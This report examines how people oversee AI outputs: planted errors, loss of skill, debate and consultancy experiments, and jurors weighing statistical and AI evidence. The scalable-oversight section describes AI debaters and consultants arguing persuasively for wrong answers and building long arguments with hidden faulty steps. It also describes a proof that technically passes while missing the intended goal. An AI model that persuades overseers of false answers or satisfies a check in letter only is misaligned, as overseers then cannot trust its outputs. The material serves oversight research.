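The debugging exercise also showed people an AI's failures, but the result was much worse. This is probably because the operators could look up data that would confirm or refute a diagnosis, whereas the people judging hotel reviews had only the review and their own impression of it. Doubting the AI can lead to a better decision when people can check its answer, but without a way to check, they can only act on their doubt by overruling the AI, which lowers accuracy if the AI is better at the task than they are.

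### When errors are rare

Even a careful overseer will probably miss a larger share of errors as errors become rarer. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools among other objects on a screen. When half of the pictures contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30%. Passport officers who rarely see a fraudulent application work in similar conditions, as will the overseers of any AI system that becomes very accurate.

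In later experiments, reported in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues traced the effect to response bias. People could tell targets from other objects as well as before, but they had become more willing to say that no target was there.

This shift is sometimes reasonable, since overseers should demand stronger evidence when errors are rare. But the low-prevalence effect does harm when a miss is much worse than a false alarm, as in airport screening, or when a flag only sends an answer to an expert for review. In those cases, it makes sense to keep overseers more suspicious than the error rate alone would justify.

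Airports keep baggage screeners alert with software that inserts images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags, then tells the screener afterwards that the weapon was a test. This gives screeners feedback that most overseers lack, and it makes targets less rare. An organisation could plant errors in AI outputs in the same way, provided that it removes every planted error before anyone relies on the output.

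### How many planted errors experts catch

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, July 2026) gives an idea of how many planted errors people might catch. Twelve people with teaching experience rated 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed with each, and could revise their own ratings. In the instructions, the researchers warned the raters that the AI could be wrong, but didn't say they had changed some of its scores by at least two points.

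The raters disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the AI's reasonable scores, which gives a d′ of about 1.1, roughly half that of the overseer in the 1,000-answer example. They caught 55% of the errors that were four points off but only 29% of those that were two points off. The researchers kept only errors that a viewer could verify from the video, so the raters had the evidence they needed. The raters had also already scored every video themselves, which most overseers don't get to do.

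About a quarter of the scores in this comparison were planted errors. If only 5% had been errors, about four in five of the raters' objections would have been mistaken.

The raters changed their own rating 21% of the time when the AI's score was a planted error and 17% when it was sound. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without revising anything. In this study, that was often the right response, because a rater who had given a video 4 and then saw the AI give it 1 could reject the AI's score by keeping the 4. In a workplace where the AI's score stands unless someone changes it, the same inaction would leave the error in place. An employer therefore has to decide what happens when the overseer does nothing, and test whether people who notice an error go on to correct it.

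The raters may have been too slow to revise when the AI was right. One video about cell division put the copying of DNA in the wrong phase. The AI detected the error, but all 12 raters, who were experts in teaching but not on this point, had accepted the explanation. One remarked that they didn't know enough biology to judge it. On the scores the researchers had left unaltered, the raters' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's assessment, though some of that drop may come from rating the videos a second time.

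### Overseers who redo the AI's work

Some overseers work hard at the wrong task. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), 12 people with marking experience in computer science or psychology checked an AI's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, about 15 seconds each. The researchers told them that university rules required a person to oversee the AI and look for errors.

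Most of them started marking every answer themselves and comparing their mark with the AI's. They couldn't finish, and many found the work frustrating. One explained that the layout looked like an ordinary exam, so they had "reverted to old habits". Marking everything does have a benefit, since a person who judges an answer without seeing the AI's mark can't be swayed by it. But it is impossible at 15 seconds an answer, and with more time it would remove most of the reason for using the AI.

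After reflection, the participants preferred to check a selection of answers, such as those with full marks or none, where they guessed the AI would do worse. They could have used the method for finding an AI's weak spots to choose which answers to check.

Some participants also had reasons not to correct an error they found. One who had looked for undeserved points felt bad about taking them away from students. Another in the same group looked instead for students the AI had marked too harshly, and was happier with the work. An overseer like this might detect errors very well but correct only those that hurt students. Training in error detection wouldn't change that, but clearly stating which errors to correct might.

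The participants then designed new screens for the task, which grouped similar answers, showed how confident the AI was, and separated finding errors from fixing them. Two groups left out the button for accepting each test because it encouraged people to mark every one. Faas and colleagues didn't measure how many errors anyone caught, so it's unknown whether these designs help people catch more.

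### Losing skill by using AI

An overseer's own judgment may also weaken if an AI does most of the judging. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this can happen within a month (MIT News publicised the experiment in June 2026 in *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*). In three sessions, two weeks apart, 67 people judged whether news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. In each session, they judged four items alone, discussed them with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the right answer, and then judged new items alone.

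The chatbot raised people's accuracy by about 21 points while they were using it. But their accuracy on the new items at the end of each session fell by 15.3 points from the first session to the last. Almost all of the decline was on fake items.

MIT News wrongly describes the 15.3-point fall as a decline from before the study started. It is the difference between two tests, both taken straight after using the chatbot. On the items people judged at the start of each session, before they had used the chatbot that day, accuracy fell by 6.8 points, with a plausible range from a fall of 15.3 points to a gain of 1.7. The clearer fall, on the tests taken after chatbot use, may therefore reflect tiredness or a brief habit of relying on the chatbot rather than a lasting loss of skill.

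The experiment also had no group that did the same task without a chatbot. Such a group's performance might have declined too, out of boredom or because the later items were harder. Rani and colleagues acknowledge that they need this comparison to find the cause of the decline. The experiment does show that a month of being persuaded of right answers didn't teach people to find them unaided.

About a quarter of the participants (18 of 67) nevertheless came to believe the chatbot was teaching them to spot fakes. The decline is an average across all participants, so it doesn't prove that these 18 got worse, but their belief isn't evidence that they improved. Trainees on the face-matching courses judged their own progress just as unreliably.

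The chatbot's conversational style may have mattered. People whose chatbot asked more guiding questions were somewhat better at spotting fakes on their own afterwards (a correlation of 0.29). But the researchers examined 21 conversational strategies and assigned none of them at random, so the result is worth following up but isn't strong enough to base a course on.

These people were using an AI as a helper, not checking it for errors. The researchers had already removed the items it got wrong, so trusting it was the best policy while they had it. An overseer has more reason to stay critical. But anyone who sees the AI's answer first, finds it right nearly every time and seldom works through a case alone gets little practice in the skill oversight depends on. MIT News also mentions a 2025 study in which doctors who had used AI became worse at detecting cancer without it.

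### Refreshers and model updates

The lessons on traffic lights and hotel reviews had no delayed test, so nobody knows how soon overseers need a refresher. There is better evidence about what a refresher should contain. In 2007 experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found that short practice sessions with many targets and full feedback helped people keep searching properly when targets became rare again and the feedback stopped. A similar session for overseers would contain many wrong outputs, enough right ones to keep people from distrusting everything, and a reminder of the real error rate. It could also include some cases to judge without the AI, to maintain that skill and check whether it is declining.

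An employer can plant errors in ordinary work to find out when an overseer needs a refresher, but only if they plant enough of them. If the overseer catches 8 of 10, the true hit rate could plausibly be from about 50% to 94%. If the overseer catches 32 of 40, the range narrows to 65% to 90%. The employer also needs to count false alarms.

People need more than a refresher after a model update, because the update can make a correct lesson harmful. The AI in the traffic light test was right on 62% of photos with one to four lights. Suppose that people are right on 72% of these photos on their own, and have learned to ignore the AI there. They are then 10 points more accurate than if they followed it. If an updated model gets 90% of the same photos right, ignoring it makes them 18 points less accurate than following it would, and people who learned the lesson well lose more than those who learned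 it poorly.

An organisation can test whether its rules about the AI's weak spots still help before the new model goes into use. The practice photos, their right answers and people's unaided judgments are still valid, so it only has to run the new model on the old photos and compare the results. It should immediately drop any rule that no longer helps. Finding new weak spots takes longer, because the organisation also has to see how people use the new model's answers. Until it has found them, overseers will be least careful with the kinds of case the old model handled well, and the update may have introduced errors there too. The first weeks after an update are therefore a good time to check a random sample of outputs in full, including those nobody has flagged.

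## Lay judges helped by AI debate, arguments or research

Researchers in scalable oversight study how people can supervise AI systems more knowledgeable than themselves. They mostly try to make the judgment easier rather than train overseers to be more skilled. One of their main ideas is to have one AI system expose the faults in another's answer.

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. In consultancy, a single AI argues for one answer, and the judge can question it. Experimenters usually choose the consultant's side at random, so it defends the wrong answer half the time. This imitates an AI that has learned to sound convincing whether or not it is right. An ordinary chatbot is right more than half the time, so a method that beats consultancy may still be no better than believing the chatbot.

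Supporters of debate expect the truth to have an advantage because they think defending a lie is harder than exposing one when both debaters are equally capable.

### A debate about supersonic flight

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people without specialist knowledge to choose between two statements about American policy in the 1970s. The correct statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market. The other was that the country paid for exploratory research and then concluded that such flights weren't viable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated the question over three rounds, with up to 100 words per turn.

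The first debater pointed out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976 and said a 1973 ban had kept it off profitable routes across America. The second argued that the research had failed and that a government can't ban something that doesn't exist.

A judge who has never heard of Concorde can still learn something when a debater names the aircraft and a date, because a lie that specific would be risky with an opponent ready to expose it. If the second debater never answers the Concorde example, the judge has a good reason to choose the first statement.

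The honest debater also weakened its argument by describing the ban as constraining "a functioning market", when by its own dates the ban came three years before Concorde carried a paying passenger. A sharp opponent could have used this to make the correct answer look false. Judges therefore have to notice when a conclusion is still better supported even though the argument for it is flawed.

### Questioning an unreliable model

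In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tested a simpler setup than debate, in which people talked to a model that was often wrong. They hired ten people through a data-labelling company. Five answered specialist exam questions, and five answered questions about a 5,000-word story that they had only five minutes to consult. Everyone answered 100 questions with the model and then others without it. The researchers left out the best performer in each group because both did better alone than the model did.

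| Share of right answers | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model with the best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |

People working with the model beat both the model and their own unaided scores, which seemed encouraging for human oversight. But they didn't improve much with experience, even though they saw the correct answer after every question and worked out tactics such as asking the model about each option separately. Accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of their work with the model. With eight participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement, but it showed no sign of a large one.

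In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) later reanalysed the transcripts and suggested a less encouraging explanation for the exam results: people may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. People did best when they didn't consult the model at all. They sent it an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong.

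A rough calculation suggests that people could have reached their actual score of 75% with this strategy alone, without judging any of the model's arguments. Suppose they knew the answers to 43 of 100 exam questions and guessed among four options on the other 57. They would guess about 14 right, which gives the 57% they scored alone. If they instead accepted the model's answer on those 57 questions, and it was right 57% of the time, they would get about 33 of them right and score 76%.

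This doesn't prove that people used the strategy. They may have asked more about the harder questions, which would explain why long conversations tended to end in wrong answers. But the calculation shows that a person and a model together can do better than either one alone, even if the person can't tell when the model is wrong. The benefit disappears once the model knows everything the person knows.

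The story questions are better evidence that people actually checked the model's answers. People couldn't have known the answers beforehand, and Recchia and colleagues found no link between longer conversations and wrong answers. Some participants asked the model for a quotation and looked it up in the story, which let them test its answer.

### Early debates with human judges

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used the same collection of stories but hid the text from the judges. The debaters could read it and quote short passages, which the software verified. Judges questioned the debaters, decided when to end the debate and chose between two answers.

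The 19 participants took turns as judges and debaters. Twelve were undergraduates from New York University's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student with years of experience in Jewish legal argument. As judges, they were non-experts only in that they hadn't read the story being debated. They learned the right answer after each session and met regularly to discuss the cases that had gone wrong.

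When people argued, judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy. When GPT-4 argued, the figures were 78% and 80%, so debate had no advantage. GPT-4 defended wrong answers poorly and kept repeating its quotations.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from AI debaters by generating several arguments at each turn and using the one that another model rated most persuasive. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy, and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers.

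Khan and colleagues recruited 30 judges through an annotation company, trained them, tested them and kept 21. They selected judges by how well they explained their verdicts and how often they agreed with one another, without using the correct answers. This is close to what a search for "superjudges" would need, since it doesn't require an answer key, but judges who share a mistake also agree with one another. Every judge in the main experiment had been both trained and selected, so the 88% accuracy doesn't show how much either step contributed.

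In both experiments, the judges could trust the quotations. An overseer checking a summary of a contract could have the same advantage, but someone checking a forecast or a medical opinion may have no text that shows whether it is correct.

### Seeing the case for both answers

Debate's advantage over consultancy doesn't show whether debate would help judges when the AI is usually right. Recchia's team tested two simpler kinds of help with such an AI, and the 2025 version of *Confirmation bias* describes both experiments in full.

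In Study 1, 192 laypeople each answered four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first answer, discussed the question with GPT-3.5 and answered again. They knew the model was usually right but sometimes wrong. The model had correctly answered three of each person's four questions when asked them directly beforehand.

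Everyone got instructions based on the tactics Bowman's participants had found useful, such as asking for specific facts first and looking for inconsistencies. A random half also read an AI-written argument for each answer before the conversation.

People's scores rose from about 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting the model's original answers. Those who had read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, but the planned tests showed no overall advantage from the arguments.

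The arguments seemed to help when the model was wrong. People who had read them were right more often in those cases, and Recchia and colleagues found no matching loss when the model was right. That is a better result than if the arguments had only made people more suspicious, but it comes from an exploratory analysis and needs to be tested again. However, the people who read the arguments had worse Brier scores.

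People were less accurate than the model because they changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. The model was originally wrong on 192 of the 768 answers, and people ended up right on 72 of those. But their overall accuracy of 71% implies that they were wrong on about 100 of the 576 answers the model had got right.

Even the 72 corrections overstate people's skill. In 20 cases, the model had given the wrong answer beforehand but supported the right one in the conversation, so people could be right just by believing it. In 40, people found contradictions in what it told them or pieced together the right answer from its replies. The remaining 12 included slips, a rule violation and apparent luck. Looking for contradictions can therefore work, but it would fail if the model were consistently wrong.

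### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

People may have needed more time and an independent source. In Study 2, 106 freelancers in Britain answered 48 questions on similar subjects over several weeks and were paid $17.50 a question. For each question, they gave their initial view, read an answer from GPT-4, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time.

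A random half also received a list of points to research, written by GPT-4. One question was which of two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" was better. The translations differed in a single word, so the first suggestion was to look up both words. This was good advice, but specialists judged that only about 40% of the suggestions across all the questions were likely to help. Unlike the coloured lights that marked doubtful advice for doctors, the lists didn't indicate whether GPT-4 was likely to be wrong.

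The group with the lists was right 73% of the time, and the group without them 74%. In both groups, research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. This still happened when Recchia and colleagues offered the last 39 participants a $15 bonus for each right answer.

Recchia and colleagues blame confirmation bias. An answer with one fatal mistake may also contain four true statements, and someone who looks those up will find four apparent reasons to believe it. A better approach is to ask which fact would decide between the two options and look that up first. Players of the bias games learned a similar habit of testing whether a hypothesis was false.

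A separate group of ten people did the same research without seeing GPT-4's answers. They were right 73% of the time on average, but their scores varied far more than those of the 106 people who saw the answers. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone who saw the answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. The group was small, and Recchia and colleagues didn't assign people to it at random. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if seeing GPT-4's answers pulled both strong and weak researchers towards GPT-4's own accuracy of 75%.

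### Judges who already have an opinion

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) studied judgments about COVID-19, a subject on which people had strong views, whereas the judges of the story debates had no reason to prefer either answer. The researchers selected 68 judges from 650 candidates, 34 with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The judges assessed claims such as that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. GPT-4o argued one side or both, and judges could ask it questions.

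| Share of right verdicts | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream judges | 64% → 71% | 63% → 56% |
| Sceptical judges | 62% → 69% | 59% → 64% |
| All judges | 63% → 70% | 61% → 60% |

Rahman and colleagues emphasise that debate's advantage over consultancy was larger for mainstream judges (15 points) than for sceptics (5 points). But debate improved each group by about 7 points. The advantages differed because consultancy made mainstream judges worse and sceptics somewhat better. The 5-point advantage among sceptics could be due to chance (the paper gives p = 0.2 in the text but describes the advantage as significant in a figure caption).

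When judges started with the right answer and a single AI consultant argued for the wrong one, only 49% still had the right answer at the end. An overseer who asks one chatbot about a claim and gets a confident argument for the wrong side is in much the same position.

Carro and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, with 507 human judges across five conditions. They kept roughly equal numbers of judges who held the correct general belief about a subject and judges who didn't, such as those who thought supersonic aircraft had never existed. Each judge saw only one debate or consultancy.

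Of the 92 people who judged a debate alone and then answered the same question again, 19 changed from wrong to right and 4 from right to wrong, raising accuracy from 41% to 58%. Among the 80 people in the consultancy group, 16 changed to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one, but their average confidence rose from 57% to 73%.

The improvement from debate was statistically significant, but with so few people, 58% accuracy is too close to 50% to distinguish from guessing. Among those who began with the wrong general belief, accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, so most still chose the wrong statement. Carro and colleagues also wrote the statements themselves and did not have specialists verify them.

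Combining judges' votes helped more. When the researchers grouped people who had read the same debate into threes, the majority was right 63% of the time. Giving more weight to confident judges raised this to 65%. In a separate condition, people who discussed the debate with other judges became more confident but no more accurate.

### Does training make a better debate judge?

The four debate experiments prepared their judges very differently:

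| Experiment | Judges and preparation | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | 19 people, mostly student debaters, with answers and group reviews | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | 21 people, kept from 30 after training and a test | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 68 people, chosen for their beliefs | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | Online participants who each saw one session | 49% | 58% |

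Debate is 9 or 10 points ahead of consultancy in every row, so its advantage doesn't seem to depend on having practised judges. The prepared judges were much more accurate overall, but they also had an easier kind of question, with certified quotations and no prior beliefs to overcome. Comparing the rows therefore can't show how much their preparation helped.

Neither these experiments nor those with a single model randomly assigned judges to training. Michael and colleagues gave every judge feedback because they wanted them all to do as well as possible. Their two best judges were right in all 36 debates they judged between them. If each judged 18, someone with average accuracy would have about a 4% chance of a perfect record, so one or two perfect records among 19 people could be luck rather than exceptional skill.

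The judges' mistakes suggest what training might improve. Michael and colleagues looked at the roughly two dozen debates in which the judge chose wrongly. In 38%, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest side, and in 29% the dishonest debater had exploited a false intuition. In a third of them, the judge stopped after one round or immediately after changing sides, before anyone could answer the latest argument. Requiring one more round would fix that without training.

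Other lessons might not last. Judges found they could catch GPT-4 by asking it to summarise the whole story, because its summary sometimes revealed the answer it was supposed to argue against. A more capable debater wouldn't make that mistake, just as newer image generators no longer draw the malformed hands that people learned to look for.

Michael and colleagues recommend calibration training and continuous feedback for future judges. A trial could give both to a random half of new judges, then test all the judges on debates about a different subject. Changing the subject matters because judges of the story questions were partly learning to predict which answer the question writer had marked as correct.

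### When experts disagree about the answer

All these experiments needed an answer key, and the key can be doubtful even for simple questions. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, debaters who had read the stories considered the official answer debatable for about 10% of questions and probably or definitely wrong for another 3%.

The problem is much greater when people judge research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested how well AI models choose between proposals for AI safety research. On 92 pairs of proposals, the best model agreed with experts' choices 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. With so few pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Sarah Wang, November 2026) repeated the test with three newer models, and two scored near chance and one below it.

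The 77% measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong. It can take years to find out whether a research idea was good, and nobody learns whether the rejected proposal would have been better unless someone pursues it. Training laypeople on these labels would teach them to predict experts' choices, including any mistakes the experts share. The same problem arose with the novices who learned to judge child welfare cases like experienced workers.

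Debate doesn't solve this problem, because a judge can find one side more convincing even when neither has enough evidence. Michael and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Barnes and Christiano, mostly on physics puzzles, in which a dishonest debater could build a long argument with a faulty step that neither side could find. Both debaters knew the conclusion was wrong, but the judge couldn't tell the argument from a long, valid one. Michael and colleagues didn't find this a significant problem in their story debates, where a short quotation could often settle a dispute.

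A judge in this position should be able to answer "I don't know", so Michael and colleagues asked their judges for probabilities. But the judges were overconfident when they were at least 90% sure. Laypeople may do better with narrower questions that have answers, such as whether a proposed experiment includes a comparison group. Specialists could then decide whether the idea is worth pursuing.

### Proofs that a computer can check

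For some questions, a program can check the argument instead of a person. A person states a claim in a formal language such as Lean, an AI writes a proof, and a small program checks that every step follows from the rules. The program rejects an invalid proof even if it is persuasive or too long for people to follow.

The overseer still has to judge whether the AI proved the right statement. Suppose a company asks for a program that sorts a list of invoices by date, along with a proof that it works. The AI proves that the program's output is always in date order. A program that deletes every invoice would also pass, because an empty list is never out of order. The statement should also have required the output to contain exactly the same invoices as the input.

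A non-expert could find this gap by asking for the statement in plain language and checking whether it still holds in a few cases, such as when the input has three invoices and the output has none. This requires no knowledge of the proof. But someone must check that the plain version matches the formal one, and a statement in advanced mathematics may rely on definitions that only specialists understand. A proof can also rest on an extra assumption that the AI added, so the overseer needs a list of every assumption the proof makes.

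Few of the judgments overseers make fit this form. A proof could establish that a benefits program calculates payments according to its written specification, but not that the specification follows the law or that the income entered for a claimant was correct.

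## Jurors, judges and people contesting automated decisions

Courts have long asked non-experts to weigh technical evidence. A jury may hear that a laboratory or software has matched the defendant to a crime, and then has to decide how much the match proves. Psychologists have studied this decision since the 1980s, mostly with hair, blood and DNA evidence. People can make the mistakes found in these studies when they judge a face recognition match or a fraud score.

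### The prosecutor's fallacy

The prosecutor's fallacy confuses the chance that an innocent man would match the evidence with the chance that a man who matches is innocent. Suppose a man's DNA matches a trace from a crime scene, and one man in a million has that DNA profile. Someone who commits the fallacy concludes that there is only a one-in-a-million chance that somebody else left the trace. Thompson and Schumann gave the fallacy its name in *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials* (1987), after an experienced prosecutor made the mistake in conversation with one of them. According to *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025), defence lawyers have used it too.

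The mistake becomes obvious once the size of the population is known. Lindsey, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (2003), in *Communicating Statistical DNA Evidence*, give the example of a country where 10 million men fit the description of the perpetrator:

- About 10 of these men have the profile, and the test will match all of them.
- The laboratory also reports a false match for 1 in 100,000 men who don't have the profile, which adds about 100.
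- So about 110 men would match, and only one of them left the trace.

If there is no other evidence and every man was equally likely beforehand to have left the trace, the chance that the defendant left it is 1 in 110, or 0.9%. Someone who commits the fallacy would put it at 99.9999%. Most of the false matches come from laboratory mistakes, so an expert who mentions only the rarity of the profile leaves out the main source of error.

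The match is still strong evidence. If other evidence had already narrowed the search to the defendant and 999 other equally likely men, the expected number of matches among the others would be only about 0.01. There would then be about a 99% chance that the defendant left the trace, although he might have left it innocently. A lawyer who calls the match worthless because 109 other men would also match commits what Thompson and Schumann call the defence attorney's fallacy. Almost none of those men have anything else linking them to the crime.

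### Which fallacy do people fall for?

In Thompson and Schumann's first experiment, 144 students read about a robber in a ski mask. A hair in the mask looked the same as the suspect's, and an expert described the rarity of such hair in one of two ways.

| | Expert gives a 2% chance of a match if the suspect is innocent | Expert says 2% of people match, or 20,000 in a city of a million |
|---|---|---|
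| Put guilt at exactly 98% (prosecutor's fallacy) | 22% | 4% |
| Gave the match no weight (defence attorney's fallacy) | 8% | 17% |
| Average estimate of guilt | 72% | 53% |

Before they heard about the hair, the students put the chance of guilt at 25% on average. Applying Bayes's rule to their starting estimates would have raised the average to 93%. The second wording prevented most cases of the prosecutor's fallacy, but it also made students more sceptical of the match, which moved their average estimate further from 93%.

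In the second experiment, 73 students read arguments for both fallacies. A detective had put a suspect's chance of guilt at 10%, then learned that the suspect had the killer's blood type, which 1 person in 100 has. Only 22% of the students recognised that both arguments were wrong, while 68% accepted the defence's and 29% accepted the prosecution's. The detective should have raised the estimate to about 92%, but the students' average answer was 28%.

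People therefore seem more likely to underuse this kind of evidence than to overuse it. However, Thompson and Schumann considered the prosecutor's fallacy the main danger for a court deciding whether to admit a statistic. A jury that ignores the statistic may reach the wrong verdict, but it would have been just as likely to do so without hearing the statistic.

### DNA evidence as counts

Lindsey and colleagues tested whether natural frequencies, the counts used in the example of the 10 million men, would help people with legal training. They gave 127 advanced law students and 27 legal professionals in Germany two realistic rape case files. The expert testified using probabilities in one file and counts in the other.

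Only one student and a few of the professionals worked out the right answers when given probabilities, compared with about 40% to 50% of students and 70% to 75% of professionals when given counts. Guilty verdicts were also one and a half to two times as common with probabilities as with counts.

Reading the counts didn't teach people to handle probabilities. Half of the participants saw the statistics as counts and, shortly afterwards, as probabilities, but they generally couldn't solve the second version. A bonus for right answers didn't help either. Most people who got the probabilities wrong had either repeated one of the expert's figures or subtracted it from 100%.

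David Kaye, the journal's editor, cautioned in the same issue that the counts already included the number of men who would match falsely, so people only had to add and divide. Rewriting 0.0001% as "one in a million" might help much less.

Counts clearly improved people's understanding of the statistics, but the experiment can't show that they improved verdicts. The DNA statistics were the same in both files, so people who had just become more reluctant to convict would also have returned fewer guilty verdicts. Another case with much stronger evidence would have shown whether counts also helped people convict when they should.

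### A more realistic trial

Real jurors hear witnesses and then discuss the case. Kaye, Hans and colleagues (2007) recreated these conditions in *Statistics in the Jury Box* by showing a 70-minute film of a bank robbery trial to 480 people who had reported for jury duty in Delaware but weren't needed. The participants then deliberated in 60 juries of eight.

Hairs from the robber's sweatshirt matched the defendant's mitochondrial DNA, which is less distinctive than ordinary DNA because everyone in a maternal line shares it. The FBI's expert testified that 1 in 5,072 white men would match, or about six men in the area. The defence's expert said the FBI should also have counted near matches, which raised the figure to 10 in 5,072, or about 57 men. The defence lawyer then argued, fallaciously, that the match was worthless. The prosecutor took care to avoid the opposite fallacy.

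About two-thirds of the jurors understood the fairly technical point that near matches had to count. But 40% agreed that the DNA evidence was completely irrelevant because other men could have left the hairs. The defence expert's correction made the match ten times weaker, but the evidence still excluded 99.8% of white men, so dismissing it altogether was an overreaction.

Kaye and colleagues estimate very roughly that 16% of the jurors who accepted the FBI's figure made the opposite mistake. The estimate is the difference between two groups. Of the jurors who accepted the figure, 55% also agreed that there was about a 1% chance that somebody else had committed the crime. Of the jurors who hadn't accepted it, 39% agreed too, presumably because they had reached 1% some other way.

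Discussion sometimes corrected the defence attorney's fallacy. One juror pointed out that the 57 men weren't all six feet tall with a scar on the face. The median estimate of the chance that the defendant was the robber rose from 80% before deliberation to 90% afterwards. But every jury saw the same case, so the rise doesn't show whether discussion made jurors more accurate or only more certain.

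### Aids and instructions for jurors

The Delaware experiment was also meant to test jury aids such as note-taking and checklists. Kaye and colleagues combine all the juries' answers on statistics, so these figures don't show whether any aid helped. In *Science in the jury box*, Hans, Kaye and colleagues describe the jurors' understanding of the DNA evidence as moderately good overall, and better among those with more education.

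Simpler aids have had disappointing results. In an experiment in *Probabilistic Scientific Evidence*, 223 mock jurors judged an arson case, some with a visual aid showing the results of tests on petrol samples. The jurors made many errors on questions about the probabilities, and neither the aid nor the wording of the testimony significantly changed their verdicts. Kaye and colleagues also list a 1999 study by Schklar and Diamond that included instructions on combining probabilities. Its mock jurors still gave DNA evidence less weight than Bayes's rule implies.

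To test whether an aid helps jurors tell strong evidence from weak, experimenters have to vary the strength of the evidence. If the aid works, jurors should become more willing to convict on a strong match and less willing to convict on a weak one. Without any aid, mock jurors have responded to the strength of DNA evidence regardless of how an expert explained it. They responded to the strength of shoeprint evidence only when the expert said how likely a random match was.

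### Training judges and lawyers

Lawyers and judges can study these errors before a case comes up. The Royal Statistical Society and the Inns of Court College of Advocacy produced a guide for barristers, *Statistics and probability for advocates*. A teaching module from the National Academies uses the US Supreme Court case *McDaniel v. Brown*. Testimony at the original trial had treated the probability of a random match as the probability that someone other than the defendant was the source of the DNA. It had also understated the chance that one of the defendant's brothers would match.

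A clear guide may help, but its clarity doesn't show that its readers decide cases more accurately. The German experiment came closest to testing this with professionals, but it gave them better numbers instead of training. A randomised trial of a course for judges could use mock cases with strong and weak statistics. Students who learned to draw natural frequencies kept the skill for weeks or months, so that method would be a reasonable one to try first.

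### AI evidence and proposed Rule 707

In US federal courts, Rule 702 requires the judge to decide whether expert testimony is reliable enough for the jury to hear. If the expert relies on AI, the judge applies the same test to the AI. The rules are less clear when the witness isn't an expert. For example, no rule clearly forbids a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit, a scenario from the legal scholar Jeffrey Bellin that Solum (2026) quotes in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*.

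Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would close the gap, but it may never take effect. After a public consultation that ended in February 2026, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) revised the draft in May but did not recommend adopting it. In June the committee above it also declined to act, sending the rule back for further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

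The Advisory Committee then scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule is needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), no version could take effect for more than three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

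Under the revised draft, anyone who offered AI output without an expert witness would have to show that the output rested on sufficient data and reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. They would usually need an expert to explain this to the judge, but in exceptional cases other proof, such as validation studies showing a low error rate, might be enough. They would also have to give the other side reasonable notice.

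This approach relies mainly on the judge to keep unreliable evidence out, so jurors have less need to recognise it themselves. That seems sensible given how jurors handle match statistics, though most judges are non-experts too. The draft's notes do give judges useful questions to ask, such as whether anyone has validated the system in conditions like those of the case, which matters for face recognition in dark police footage.

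The notes also suggest that judges warn jurors not to assume that machine-generated evidence is reliable. A general warning like this doesn't help jurors tell good evidence from bad. When the Estonian pupils read about ChatGPT's mistakes, they rejected more of its right answers without clearly catching more of its wrong ones. Telling jurors how often the software had been wrong in similar cases would be more useful.

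Some commenters on the original draft thought there was no problem to solve yet, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Many objected that the draft's term "machine-generated" was too broad, and the revised version refers to "artificial intelligence" instead.

Bellin proposes using the hearsay rule, which restricts second-hand statements. The Advisory Committee thinks that rule probably doesn't apply, because its purpose is to let the other side cross-examine whoever made the statement, and nobody can cross-examine a program.

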